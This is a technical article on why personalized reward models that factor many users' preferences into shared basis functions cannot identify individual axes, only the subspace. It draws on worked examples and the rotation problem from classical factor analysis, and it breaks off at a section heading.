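# Rotational non-uniqueness and identifiability of learned preference factors

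## How preference models factor many people's rewards

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of several options a person will choose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit one to people's judgements about pairs of responses, then train a large language model to write responses that the preference model scores highly. Most preference models give everybody the same scores. Some newer ones give each person separate scores, all built from a few shared scoring functions that the model learns from the comparisons. Quite different sets of shared functions can predict exactly the same choices, so the learned functions may not match the criteria people judge by, such as formality or conciseness. Psychologists have long known this problem from factor analysis, where they call it rotation.

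### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

To produce the raw data, an annotator reads a prompt $x$ and two responses, $y$ and $y'$, and picks the better one. The annotator doesn't have to explain the choice, which helps because people often cannot say why they prefer one response to another.

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns these picks into numbers. It assumes that each response has a score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of choosing $y$ over $y'$ depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

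$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so the annotator picks $y$ 50% of the time when the gap is 0, about 73% when it is 1, and about 88% when it is 2. To fit the model, a developer searches for the reward function that makes the observed picks most probable. In practice the reward function is a neural network, and the search adjusts its parameters.

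A single reward function for everybody treats disagreement between people as noise. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that always gives the majority's answer disappoints 49% of people every time, and one that mixes the answers in proportion disappoints everyone about half the time. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal response and another who prefers a casual one. A shared reward function scores the two responses about equally, so it fits neither user.

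### The factorization

A separate reward model for each person would avoid the averaging, but hardly anyone will answer enough questions to train one. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained on one user's answers needed more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance.

Reward factorization is a compromise between the two. It writes user $u$'s reward as a weighted sum of $K$ functions that all users share:

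$$r_u(x,y) = w_u \cdot \phi(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y).$$

The functions $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ are the basis reward functions, and the vector $w_u$ holds the user weights, which measure how much each function counts for user $u$. $K$ is small; Shenfeld and colleagues used six or eight. Shenfeld and colleagues, Barreto and colleagues, and Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025, *LoRe*) proposed essentially this architecture at about the same time, under three different names. The idea is older, and Bose and colleagues trace it to collaborative ranking, which infers one person's tastes from those of others.

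The model can be written as a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, where each cell holds the reward gap that the user assigns to the pair. By the formula above, the cell for user $u$ and pair $m$ is $w_u \cdot \Delta\phi_m$, where $\Delta\phi_m$ is the vector of gaps between the two responses on the $K$ basis functions. The table is therefore the product of a users-by-$K$ matrix and a $K$-by-pairs matrix, so its rank is at most $K$, meaning that every row is a linear combination of the same $K$ rows. Applying $\sigma$ to each cell gives the choice probabilities. The data are binary choices drawn with those probabilities, and most cells have no observed choice.

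One data set in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments has 84 simulated users and 100 pairs, so the full table has 8,400 cells, but with eight basis functions the two factors hold only 1,472 numbers. In their larger data set, the simulated answers cover about 3% of the table, and a fit can estimate the rest only because the rank is low.

A table has no column for a response that nobody has compared yet, and language models constantly produce new responses. So researchers replace the columns with a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns $K$ numbers. They usually start with an existing model whose final layer would turn the embedding of the prompt and response (an internal vector) into a single score, and replace that layer with one that has $K$ outputs. Barreto and colleagues did this with Gemma, a two-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. In the simplest variant,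 only the new layer is trained, so each basis reward function is a direction in the embedding space.

For a new user, the network stays frozen and only the $K$ weights are estimated. This is ordinary logistic regression, which has no misleading local optima. Barreto and colleagues could adapt their model to a simulated new user from 30 ranked pairs, and with only 10 it still predicted around 70% of the user's choices. Shenfeld and colleagues choose each question to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the weights, and they needed 15 answers where randomly chosen questions took more than 40. After 15 comparisons each, the 28 volunteers in their study preferred the personalized responses to OpenAI's default GPT-4o responses 67% of the time.

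Some weighted-sum models learn the functions and the weights separately. *FaST* (2025) uses a frozen reward model for each feature and learns only the user's weights, so each function's meaning is fixed before any user's weights are learned. The factorizations above learn both the functions and the weights from the same comparisons, and any labels for the functions have to be added afterwards.

### Three claims about a fitted model

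If a developer fits such a model and it works well, they might then make at least three claims.

1. **The prediction claim:** the model predicts which responses people will choose.
2. **The subspace claim:** the basis reward functions, taken together, can form the same set of reward functions as the true ones.
3. **The axis claim:** a particular output, the third one for example, *is* formality.

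Papers in this literature often go from claiming that the learned factors predict preferences to claiming that each factor has its own meaning, without noting that these are separate claims. Barreto and colleagues write that each learned dimension "can be interpreted as a criterion used by humans to express their preferences". Lee and colleagues describe each basis function as scoring a distinct style, such as conciseness or formality, but their primary measure, the share of unseen comparisons that the model gets right, tests only the claim about prediction.

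Even the prediction claim is weaker for real people than the results on simulated users suggest. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each user's weights into a part common to the population and a part specific to the user, then deleted the specific part. On Community Alignment, a data set of comparisons by people in five countries, held-out accuracy changed by −0.0007, well within the noise. On PRISM, which draws on 1,500 people in 75 countries, the user-specific part did not reliably help either. The method recovered individual preferences that the researchers had planted in the data, though they acknowledge that it could have missed weaker or differently encoded ones. They also found a formatting error in the code released with *LoRe* that added a distinguishing mark to every rejected response. Fixing it lowered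 accuracy from about 0.98 to about 0.59, and they report from correspondence with Bose and colleagues that the error also affected the published figures.

This also matters for the other two claims. If the fitted users barely differ from one another, the comparisons reveal little more than a single shared direction. The remaining dimensions may then be mostly noise, with no real variation for a label to describe.

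Good prediction does not guarantee the subspace claim either. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves, for the class of models it studies, that two models can both come arbitrarily close to the best possible fit and still have entirely dissimilar internal representations. It also gives a stricter measure of closeness under which the representations must agree, but only up to an invertible linear transformation. A synthetic test by Eldagla and colleagues suggests that good prediction is not enough for preference models either. On one split of their data, a simulated user's own fitted reward direction predicted 91% of held-out choices, against 52% for a single direction shared by everyone. Yet when they varied how far apart the simulated users were, the fitted direction lay closest to the right user's true direction for only about half of the users.

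### A two-function example

A quantity in a model is identifiable if, under the model's assumptions, the distribution of the observed data is consistent with only one value of it. If two values predict exactly the same choices, no amount of data can distinguish them, so the quantity is not identifiable. Rewards in the Bradley–Terry model are not identifiable, for example, because adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the gaps between rewards, and therefore the choice probabilities, unchanged. This is usually harmless, because choosing a response depends only on how its reward compares with those of other responses to the same prompt.

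The factorization also allows a less harmless kind of non-uniqueness. Suppose $K = 2$, $\phi_1$ scores formality and $\phi_2$ scores conciseness. Ana's weights are (3, 1) and Ben's are (1, 1). They compare two responses, and the first is one point more formal and two points less concise than the second. Another analyst fits the same data using $\phi_1 + \phi_2$ and $\phi_1 - \phi_2$ as the two functions, and gets different weights.

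| | Formality and conciseness | Their sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two responses | (1, −2) | (−1, 3) |
| Ana's weights | (3, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Ben's weights | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Ana's reward gap | 1 | 1 |
| Ben's reward gap | −1 | −1 |

Both analysts predict that Ana picks the first response 73% of the time and Ben picks it 27% of the time. They will agree on every other pair too, because $2(\phi_1+\phi_2) + (\phi_1-\phi_2)$ equals $3\phi_1 + \phi_2$, and the two expressions for Ben's reward are also equal.

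The reward subspace is the set of all weighted sums of the basis reward functions. Here it is a plane, and it is the same for both analysts. An axis is a single basis direction within it. The first analyst's axes are formality and conciseness, and the second analyst uses neither. A quantity is invariant if it is the same in every equally good basis. Ana's reward function and the 73% are invariant. Her first weight is not, because it is 3 for one analyst and 2 for the other. The number of criteria Ben judges by also depends on the basis, since it is two in the first analysis and one in the second.

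### What rests on the axis claim

Much personalization does not require identifying a unique basis for the factors. To rank responses for Ana, a system needs only her total reward, which is the same in both bases. The system can also use either basis to steer a language model with weights inferred from her answers, as long as it uses the weights with the basis they came from.

Labelling a dimension requires identifying a particular set of axes. Shenfeld and colleagues took the directions along which their learned scores varied most (the principal components), showed GPT-4 the responses at the two ends of each, and asked for a short description. Some of the descriptions, such as "Informal vs. Formal", closely resembled attributes they had used to generate the data. This is encouraging, but they could check the labels only because they had built the simulated users from seven known attributes.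 Real users' attributes aren't known in advance, and a language model will produce a description whether or not the direction corresponds to anything people judge by.

User controls are a second case. Developers already train separate reward functions for properties they have named in advance, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and adjust the balance between them. They could offer a similar slider for a learned dimension, but its effect would depend on the choice of basis. In the example, turning up the first weight makes responses more formal under the first analyst's basis, but rewards both formality and conciseness under the second's. With the second basis, a user who wanted only formality would also get terser responses, and the developer could not have detected this problem from the model's accuracy.

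Mistakes would probably do the most harm in auditing. A reward model determines which behaviour training will encourage, so an auditor has good reason to check it for dimensions that reward undesirable behaviour, such as flattery. One common check measures the angle between a learned direction and a direction that represents the concept. Eldagla and colleagues point out that in their model, where weights can take either sign, a change of basis can give a single basis direction any alignment with a concept without changing any predictions. They therefore report only quantities that don't depend on the basis, such as the direction of a user's whole reward.

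Held-out comparisons can test the prediction claim directly. Whether comparisons could support the subspace or axis claim, even with unlimited users and answers, depends on how many other choices of $\phi$ and $w$ would leave every probability in the table unchanged.

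## Why the data fix the subspace but not the axes

Infinitely many choices of basis reward functions and user weights fit the data equally well. Under fairly mild conditions, any one of them can be turned into any other by mixing the basis reward functions and then undoing the mixing in the user weights.

### Mixing and unmixing

Take any $K \times K$ matrix $R$ that has an inverse. Replace the vector of basis reward functions $\phi$ with $R\phi$, so that each new function is a weighted sum of the old ones. Then replace each user's weights $w_u$ with $R^{-\top}w_u$, where $R^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse of $R$. User $u$'s reward becomes

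$$(R^{-\top}w_u)\cdot(R\phi) = w_u^\top R^{-1}R\,\phi = w_u\cdot\phi.$$

The mixing matrix $R$ and its inverse $R^{-1}$ cancel, so all rewards and choice probabilities stay the same. In the example of Ana and Ben, the rows of $R$ were (1, 1) and (1, −1), which turned formality and conciseness into their sum and difference.

This ambiguity matters in practice because the model can usually represent the mixed functions. The last layer of the network computes $K$ weighted sums of the embedding. Mixing them produces $K$ other weighted sums, which the same layer can compute with different parameters. A developer who trains the model twice from different random starting points can therefore get two different bases that give the same predictions.

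### No other alternatives

Could another exact fit differ in some further way, for example by using a function from outside the reward subspace? It can't if the true model meets two conditions:

- At least $K$ users have linearly independent weight vectors, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.
- At least $K$ pairs of responses have linearly independent gap vectors $\Delta\phi_m$.

Suppose another model with $K$ functions $\phi'$ and weights $w'_u$ gives every user the same choice probability on every pair.

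1. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so equal probabilities mean equal reward gaps: $w_u\cdot\Delta\phi_m = w'_u\cdot\Delta\phi'_m$ for every user and pair.
2. Put the weights of $K$ independent users in the rows of a matrix $W_0$, and the gap vectors of $K$ independent pairs in the columns of $D_0$. Let $W'_0$ and $D'_0$ hold the other model's values for the same users and pairs. Then $W_0D_0 = W'_0D'_0$. The left side has an inverse, so $W'_0$ must have one too.
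3. For every pair, $W_0\Delta\phi_m = W'_0\Delta\phi'_m$. Hence $\Delta\phi'_m = R\,\Delta\phi_m$ with $R = W_0'^{-1}W_0$, and this $R$ is the same for all pairs.
4. Substituting this into step 1 gives $w_u\cdot\Delta\phi_m = (R^\top w'_u)\cdot\Delta\phi_m$. The gap vectors span all $K$ dimensions, so $w_u = R^\top w'_u$, or $w'_u = R^{-\top}w_u$.

So the other model is the true one with its factors mixed, at least as far as reward gaps go. The proof doesn't depend on how $\phi$ computes its outputs, so it applies to both deep networks and lookup tables. It does require the reward to be linear in $\phi$; nonlinear models allow many more alternatives.

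In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved essentially this for a broad family of neural networks. These networks score each candidate by the dot product of its representation with the input's, then turn the scores into probabilities. If the input is a user and the candidates are two responses, this is the preference model above. Roeder and colleagues also trained two networks on the same text. The learned representations looked different, but a linear map fitted afterwards aligned one with the other.

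Their version of the second condition requires the candidates to be diverse enough. They call this mild because randomly initialized networks have zero probability of violating it exactly. That argument is weaker for the condition on users, whose preferences aren't randomly initialized. With finite data, nearly parallel weight vectors are almost as bad as exactly parallel ones, and the results on Community Alignment and PRISM suggest that real users' fitted weights may be nearly parallel.

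### An example with three users

Let $\phi_1$ be formality and $\phi_2$ conciseness again. In pair A, one response is two points more formal than the other and equally concise, so the gap vector is (2, 0). In pair B the gap vector is (0, 1). Cleo cares only about formality, Dan cares only about conciseness, and Ben weights them equally, as before.

Now rotate the basis by 45 degrees, using

$$R = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

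A rotation is a mixing matrix that preserves lengths and angles (by convention this includes reflections). For a rotation, $R^{-\top} = R$, so the same matrix transforms both the weights and the gap vectors. The last column of the table uses a mixing matrix that is not a rotation, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). It keeps conciseness and replaces formality with the sum of the two.

| | Formality and conciseness | Rotated by 45° | Sum and conciseness |
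|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | (2, 0) | (1.41, −1.41) | (2, 0) |
| Pair B | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 1) |
| Cleo's weights | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) | (1, −1) |
| Dan's weights | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) |
| Ben's weights | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Angle between Cleo and Dan | 90° | 90° | 135° |
| Angle between Dan and Ben | 45° | 45° | 90° |

In all three bases, Cleo's reward gaps on A and B are 2 and 0, Dan's are 0 and 1, and Ben's are 2 and 1. But after the rotation, Ben seems to care about one thing because he has only one nonzero weight, as he did in the sum-and-difference basis. Cleo, who does care about one thing, now has two nonzero weights.

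The basis in the last column also changes the angles between users' weight vectors. Dan and Ben both value conciseness, and their vectors are 45 degrees apart in the original basis but perpendicular in this one. A developer who grouped users by these angles would get different groups from two models that make identical predictions.

Ben's weights equal Cleo's plus Dan's in every column. Mixing never changes linear relations like this one, because it multiplies all the weight vectors by the same matrix.

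### Counting the freedom

A mixing matrix has $K^2$ entries, which can take almost any values, so with eight basis functions there are 64 free parameters. Counting the parameters of the table of reward gaps gives the same number. A table of rank $K$ with $N$ rows and $P$ columns has $K(N+P-K)$ degrees of freedom, while its two factors contain $K(N+P)$ numbers. For Shenfeld and colleagues' 84 users and 100 pairs, the factors contain 1,472 numbers but the table has only 1,408 degrees of freedom, and the remaining 64 describe the choice of basis.

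Rotations satisfy $R^\top R = I$, which gives $K(K+1)/2$ separate equations and leaves $K(K-1)/2$ free parameters, one for each pair of functions that an analyst could rotate into each other. For eight functions, that is 28. If some further assumption rules out continuous rotation as well, only the order and signs of the functions remain undetermined. There are $2^K K!$ such arrangements, about 10 million for eight functions, but they are mostly harmless because they only renumber the functions or swap "formal" for "informal".

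| Is it identifiable when the remaining freedom is... | any mixing matrix | rotations | order and sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's reward gaps and choice probabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The reward subspace, as far as gaps show it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relations such as "Ben's weights are Cleo's plus Dan's" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lengths of weight vectors and angles between them | No | Yes | Yes |
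| Which of a user's weights are zero | No | No | Yes, up to order |
| A user's weight on one function | No | No | Yes, up to order and sign |

The sign of a basis function can matter when someone uses the function without its weights. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) studies a model with one shared reward function $r$ for simulated control tasks. Each expert $k$ has a trust weight $\alpha_k$, which is positive for reliable experts, near zero for random ones and negative for those who consistently prefer the worse behaviour. Because $K=1$, the mixing matrix is a single number, and scaling the largest trust weight to size 1 leaves only that number's sign free. Flipping the signs of $r$ and every $\alpha_k$ changes no predictions. But the researchers train the controller on $r$ itself, so the wrong sign teaches it the opposite of what they want. They choose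 the sign by assuming that reliable experts outnumber adversarial ones. In synthetic tests where this was true, their method found the right sign about 99% of the time.

### What penalties remove

Developers usually add a regularization penalty to the likelihood objective to discourage large values. How much this penalty narrows the choice of basis depends on what it penalizes.

Let $W$ be the matrix of user weights and $\Phi$ the matrix whose columns are the gap vectors. The table of reward gaps is then $G = W\Phi$. The notation $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ means the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

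The penalty $\lambda\lVert W\Phi\rVert_F^2$, where $\lambda$ sets its strength, depends only on the product $W\Phi$. Mixing doesn't change this product, so all 64 parameters remain free. Eldagla and colleagues penalize products and accept this freedom, and there can be good reasons to do so. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, note that in linear models this penalty is equivalent to randomly dropping inputs during training, and they cite experiments where it predicted held-out data better than separate penalties on the factors.

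Now suppose the penalty is $\lVert W\rVert_F^2 + \lVert\Phi\rVert_F^2$. In the three-user example it equals 9 in the original basis, 9 after the rotation and 10 in the last column of the table. Rotations never change it, but most other mixing matrices do. Its smallest possible value for a given table is known exactly:

$$\min_{W\Phi = G}\ \tfrac12\left(\lVert W\rVert_F^2 + \lVert\Phi\rVert_F^2\right) = \lVert G\rVert_* = \sum_i s_i.$$

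The numbers $s_i$ are the singular values of $G$, which measure how much of the table lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Their sum is the nuclear norm. *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization* (2007) proves the corresponding equivalence for tables that are only partly observed. The minimum comes from the decomposition $G = USV^\top$, where the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $S$ is diagonal with entries $s_i$. Setting $W = US^{1/2}$ and $\Phi = S^{1/2}V^\top$ reproduces $G$, and the squared entries of each factor add up to $\sum_i s_i$. For any rotation $Q$, the factors $WQ$ and $Q^\top\Phi$ also reproduce $G$ and have the same sums of squares, so this penalty removes 36 of the 64 parameters and leaves the 28 that describe rotations.

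The penalty $\lVert W\rVert_F^2 + \lVert\Phi\rVert_F^2$ may also exclude the correct axes. In the example, its minimum is about 8.23, but the formality and conciseness basis scores 9. Rescaling the two functions can't reduce the score to the minimum, because every minimizing $(W, \Phi)$ satisfies $W^\top W = \Phi\Phi^\top$. In the formality and conciseness basis, the off-diagonal entry of $\Phi\Phi^\top$ is 0 at any scale because neither compared pair differs on both criteria, but the off-diagonal entry of $W^\top W$ is never 0 because Ben weights both. Therefore, no basis that minimizes the penalty has formality and conciseness as its two axes.

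Shenfeld and colleagues, who traced unstable training to the non-uniqueness, penalize only the user weights. With no limit on the functions, this penalty can always be reduced, because halving every weight and doubling every function cuts it to a quarter without changing the predictions. In practice, finite training presumably limits how large the functions get, and the researchers report that the penalty made training converge more consistently. That's a good reason to use it, but rotating the weights doesn't change their lengths, so the penalty is the same for every rotation.

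Penalizing both factors can also change the subspace. In the linear models that Steck and colleagues analyse, the penalty subtracts $\lambda$ from every singular value and sets those smaller than $\lambda$ to zero. If few users in the data weight a criterion, or if the responses hardly differ on it, its singular value will tend to be small, and the fit may omit that criterion completely. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, found a similar effect in pairs of matrices that language models multiply together. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's parameters during training, significantly reduced the rank of the products, and low rank could damage performance.

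### Similarity between users

Learned weights can be used to find people with similar tastes. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two people's weight vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

In the original basis, Cleo and Ben have a cosine similarity of 0.71. If an analyst divides the formality function by 10 and multiplies everyone's formality weights by 10, Cleo's weights are (10, 0), Ben's are (10, 1), and their similarity is 0.995. Multiplying the function by 10 instead gives (0.1, 0) and (0.1, 1), with a similarity of about 0.10. The predictions are the same in all three cases.

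Steck and colleagues showed this for recommender systems, which factor a table of users and items in much the same way. If the penalty is on the product, the developer can rescale each dimension freely. When there are as many dimensions as items, one choice of scale makes the similarity between any two different items exactly 0. Another gives users the same similarities as the raw data, as if the model had learned nothing about them. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters and fitted a model with 50 dimensions. Three reasonable choices of scale produced very different item similarities.

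With separate penalties on both factors, the similarities are unique because rotations preserve angles. But they may not be the best measure of similarity in meaning, a question Steck and colleagues leave open. In the three-user example, the minimizing bases give Cleo and Dan a similarity of −0.25, although one cares only about formality and the other only about conciseness. Adding more users like Ben would change that number even if Cleo's and Dan's preferences stayed the same.

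Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the result but blames the training method. He proposes making every embedding have length 1 during training, so that rescaling a dimension would break the constraint. Normalizing afterwards doesn't help, because the arbitrary scale has already affected the angles. The idea is sound, but the proof has a gap, because stretching one dimension can compensate for shrinking another. For example, multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 turns the embeddings (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) into (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). Both still have length 1, but their similarity has gone from 0 to 0.5.

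The constraint can rule out every mixing matrix except rotations, but this takes at least $K(K+1)/2$ suitably different embeddings, or 36 for eight functions. The similarities are then well defined, but the axes can still rotate. Applying the constraint to user weights would mean assuming that everyone's preferences are equally strong overall, which seems unlikely.

A safer remedy, which Steck and colleagues also suggest, is to compare the model's predictions rather than its embeddings. Cleo's predicted gaps on pairs A and B are (2, 0) and Ben's are (2, 1), which gives a similarity of 0.89 in every basis. This similarity still depends on the choice of pairs. If the responses in pair A differed by one point of formality instead of two, it would be 0.71. A developer who reports such a similarity should also report which pairs were used.

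### When the data miss the subspace too

This assumes that enough suitably different users judged enough suitably different pairs, and that the developer chose the right $K$. Otherwise, the data may not determine even the reward subspace.

The simplest way the data can fail to fix the subspace is by including too few different users. If Ben were the only user, the model could learn $\phi_1 + \phi_2$ from his choices, but it could not separate formality from conciseness or predict what Cleo would choose. A thousand users with weights proportional to Ben's would be no better. In general, if the users' weights span only $L$ dimensions, the data can determine only an $L$-dimensional part of the subspace.

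Discarding users' identities can be just as harmful. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) study a model in which the rewards of $n$ responses vary across a population according to a Gaussian distribution. The correlations matter for personalization because they determine what liking one response implies about liking another. They prove that with three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations give the same probability for every pairwise choice. This is plausible because three responses have four free parameters, after removing an overall shift and scale, but only three pairwise probabilities. For example, if all the means are equal, every pairwise choice is 50:50 whatever the correlations. Asking people for the best of three responses identifies the correlations. Collecting several answers from the same person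 can also identify them, which is why reward factorization needs to record who made each choice. If every annotator made only one comparison, these records would contain no more information than the pooled probabilities.

Users also need to judge some of the same pairs. If two groups judge separate sets of pairs, an analyst using a plain table could apply one mixing matrix to the first group's weights and pairs and a different one to the second group's. Weights of (1, 0) could then mean formality in one group and conciseness in the other, and the model could not predict one group's choices on the other group's pairs. If each group's data are rich enough to determine its own factors up to mixing, $K$ shared pairs with independent gap vectors are enough to force the two matrices to be equal.

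A neural network that takes the responses as input can connect the groups even if they share no pairs, but this assumes that what it learns from one set of text carries over to the other. Eldagla and colleagues had all 60 of their synthetic users judge responses from one pool of 1,200. If they had written separate responses for each user, a single direction that detected whom a response was written for could have predicted everybody's choices without any personalization.

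If a table has fewer observed cells than degrees of freedom, infinitely many tables of the same rank will generally fit those cells. In an experiment in *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization*, recovering a 46-by-81 image of rank 5, which has 610 degrees of freedom, took about 1,200 measurements. Each measurement was an exact number that combined all the pixels, so a table of yes-or-no choices probably needs considerably more observations.

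Choosing $K$ is also difficult. If it is too small, the model cannot contain the whole subspace. If it is too large, the fitted subspace can contain functions that have nothing to do with anyone's preferences. Suppose the truth has two functions and a developer fits three. Let $\psi$ be any function at all, such as the number of commas in a response. The basis $(\phi_1+\psi,\ \phi_2,\ \psi)$ with weights $(w_1,\ w_2,\ -w_1)$ fits perfectly, because the commas cancel:

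$$w_1(\phi_1+\psi) + w_2\phi_2 - w_1\psi = w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2.$$

An auditor who looked at the first function would find that it rewards commas, though no user does.

Held-out accuracy is a poor guide to the right $K$. Eldagla and colleagues built their synthetic users from ten partly overlapping concepts, yet a model with a single basis function and weights of either sign already predicted 89% of held-out choices, and accuracy levelled off by $K=4$. On the real comparisons in Community Alignment, their model beat the pretrained reward model by about three percentage points at every $K$ they tried from 1 to 20. The *LoRe* model got worse as $K$ grew. It reached 99.5% accuracy on its training data but only 61% on held-out data, so its extra functions were probably fitting noise in the training set.

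Finally, comparisons leave some offsets and scales undetermined even when everything else goes well. Since adding a constant to every reward for a prompt has no effect on choices, the most the data can establish is

$$\phi'(x,y) = R\,\phi(x,y) + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is any vector that depends on the prompt alone. Strictly speaking, then, the data determine the reward subspace only up to functions of the prompt. This matters when someone compares scores across prompts. If an auditor finds that a learned function gives higher scores to responses about medicine than to responses about sport, the whole difference could come from $c(x)$.

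The Bradley–Terry model can fix the scale of the rewards only because it assumes a fixed amount of noise. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the model also learns the amount of noise, multiplying all the rewards and noise levels by the same positive number does not change the model's predictions. The same problem arises if some users choose more carefully than others. Weights of (2, 2) could belong to someone who cares twice as much as Ben about both criteria, or to someone who cares as much as Ben but makes fewer mistakes.

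## Rotation in classical factor analysis and the convention of principal components

Psychologists ran into this problem in the 1930s, when they tried to infer people's mental abilities from their test scores using factor analysis. This method explains the correlations among many measurements by a few unobserved variables, called factors. Charles Spearman had started in 1904 with a single factor, general ability. When Louis Thurstone extended the method to several factors, he had to choose where to put the axes, because the correlations alone did not determine their position.

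### The factor model

Anderson and Rubin (1956), in *Statistical Inference in Factor Analysis*, gave statisticians a unified treatment of the model. Each person takes $p$ tests, and the person's scores form a vector

$$X = \mu + \Lambda f + U.$$

Here $\mu$ is the vector of average scores and $f$ is the vector of the person's $K$ factors. The $p \times K$ matrix $\Lambda$ contains the loadings, which measure how much each test score depends on each factor. $U$ is the part of each score that the factors do not explain, such as measurement error or a skill that only one test requires.

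Reward factorization has the same form, with a user in place of the person and a pair of responses in place of a test. The user weights correspond to $f$, and the gap vectors $\Delta\phi_m$ to the rows of $\Lambda$. The main difference is that each observation is a choice between two responses rather than a numerical score.

The classical model assumes that the factors are uncorrelated and have variance 1. It also assumes that the unexplained parts are uncorrelated with the factors and with each other, so their covariance matrix $\Psi$ is diagonal. The covariance matrix of the scores is then

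$$\mathrm{Cov}(X) = \Lambda\Lambda^\top + \Psi.$$

For any rotation $Q$, replacing $\Lambda$ with $\Lambda Q$ and $f$ with $Q^\top f$ leaves the scores unchanged, because the two changes cancel, as in reward factorization. The covariance is also unchanged, since $(\Lambda Q)(\Lambda Q)^\top = \Lambda\Lambda^\top$. The new factors are still uncorrelated with variance 1, so they satisfy the same assumptions as the old ones. If the factors and errors are Gaussian, the mean and covariance determine the whole distribution of the scores, so no amount of data can distinguish one rotation from another.

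The table gives an invented example with four tests, whose scores all have variance 1.

| Test | Loadings on verbal and numerical ability | Loadings after a 45° rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | (0.8, 0) | (0.57, −0.57) |
| Reading | (0.6, 0) | (0.42, −0.42) |
| Arithmetic | (0, 0.8) | (0.57, 0.57) |
| Word problems | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.71, 0) |

The correlation between two tests is the dot product of their rows. Both columns give 0.40 for vocabulary and word problems, and the other correlations match too. But a psychologist who saw only the middle column would probably describe a verbal ability and a numerical one, while one who saw only the last column would describe a general ability that helps with every test, plus a leaning towards numbers or words.

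The factors can only be rotated here because the model assumes they are uncorrelated. Anderson and Rubin note that without this assumption, any invertible matrix can transform the factors. The same is true in reward factorization. The assumption appealed to psychologists who considered mental factors uncorrelated by definition, though Thurstone allowed correlated ones. For preferences, the assumption would mean that people who value formality are no more or less likely than others to value conciseness, and there is no obvious reason to expect this.

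Anderson and Rubin also had to show that $\Lambda\Lambda^\top$ can be separated from $\Psi$. They proved that it can if, after removing any one test, the remaining tests still include two non-overlapping sets of $K$ tests with linearly independent loadings. This takes at least $2K+1$ tests, or 17 for eight factors. They considered the condition stronger than necessary, and by a rough count of equations and unknowns, 13 tests could be enough. This step is unnecessary in the Bradley–Terry model because the amount of noise is fixed in advance.

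### Thurstone's simple structure

Thurstone had been defending an answer, simple structure, for two decades when Anderson and Rubin published their paper. This means rotating the axes until as many loadings as possible are zero. The idea is that a vocabulary test shouldn't need every mental ability, so on the right axes most tests should load on only a few factors. In the example, the verbal and numerical axes give three zeros and the rotated axes give one, so Thurstone would have chosen the first pair.

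Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, reproduce Thurstone's five rules from 1947. Each test should have at least one zero loading, and each factor should have zero loadings on a sizeable set of tests. The other three rules apply to each pair of factors. Several tests should load on one factor but not the other, few should load on both, and when there are four or more factors, a large share should load on neither. If an analyst plots the loadings on two such factors against each other, most points lie near the origin or along two "radial streaks", and the axes should run along the streaks.

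Thurstone's rules require far more zeros than a rotation can normally produce. An analyst can always find a rotation that gives $K(K-1)/2$ zeros, one for each free parameter of the rotation. With 100 pairs of responses and eight basis reward functions, that is 28 zeros among 800 loadings, whereas Thurstone's first rule alone requires at least 100. Finding a rotation that gives that many is evidence of a real pattern in the loadings.

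Such a pattern may not exist. Thurstone discussed a plot whose points fill a circle evenly, and wrote that it "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn". He also admitted that he had no proof that a simple structure is unique, and said only that his five rules were probably sufficient. Rohe and Zeng point out that one of the rules cannot be satisfied as written, because it requires $K$ linearly independent tests with zero loadings on the same factor, and at most $K-1$ can exist.

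Thurstone complained of "a storm of protest from the statisticians". Textbooks still teach that the rotation is arbitrary but makes factors easier to interpret. Rohe and Zeng argue that rotating for sparsity can recover the true factors if they are independent and suitably non-Gaussian, a case that Anderson and Rubin's result doesn't cover.

### Two pairs of axes for mood

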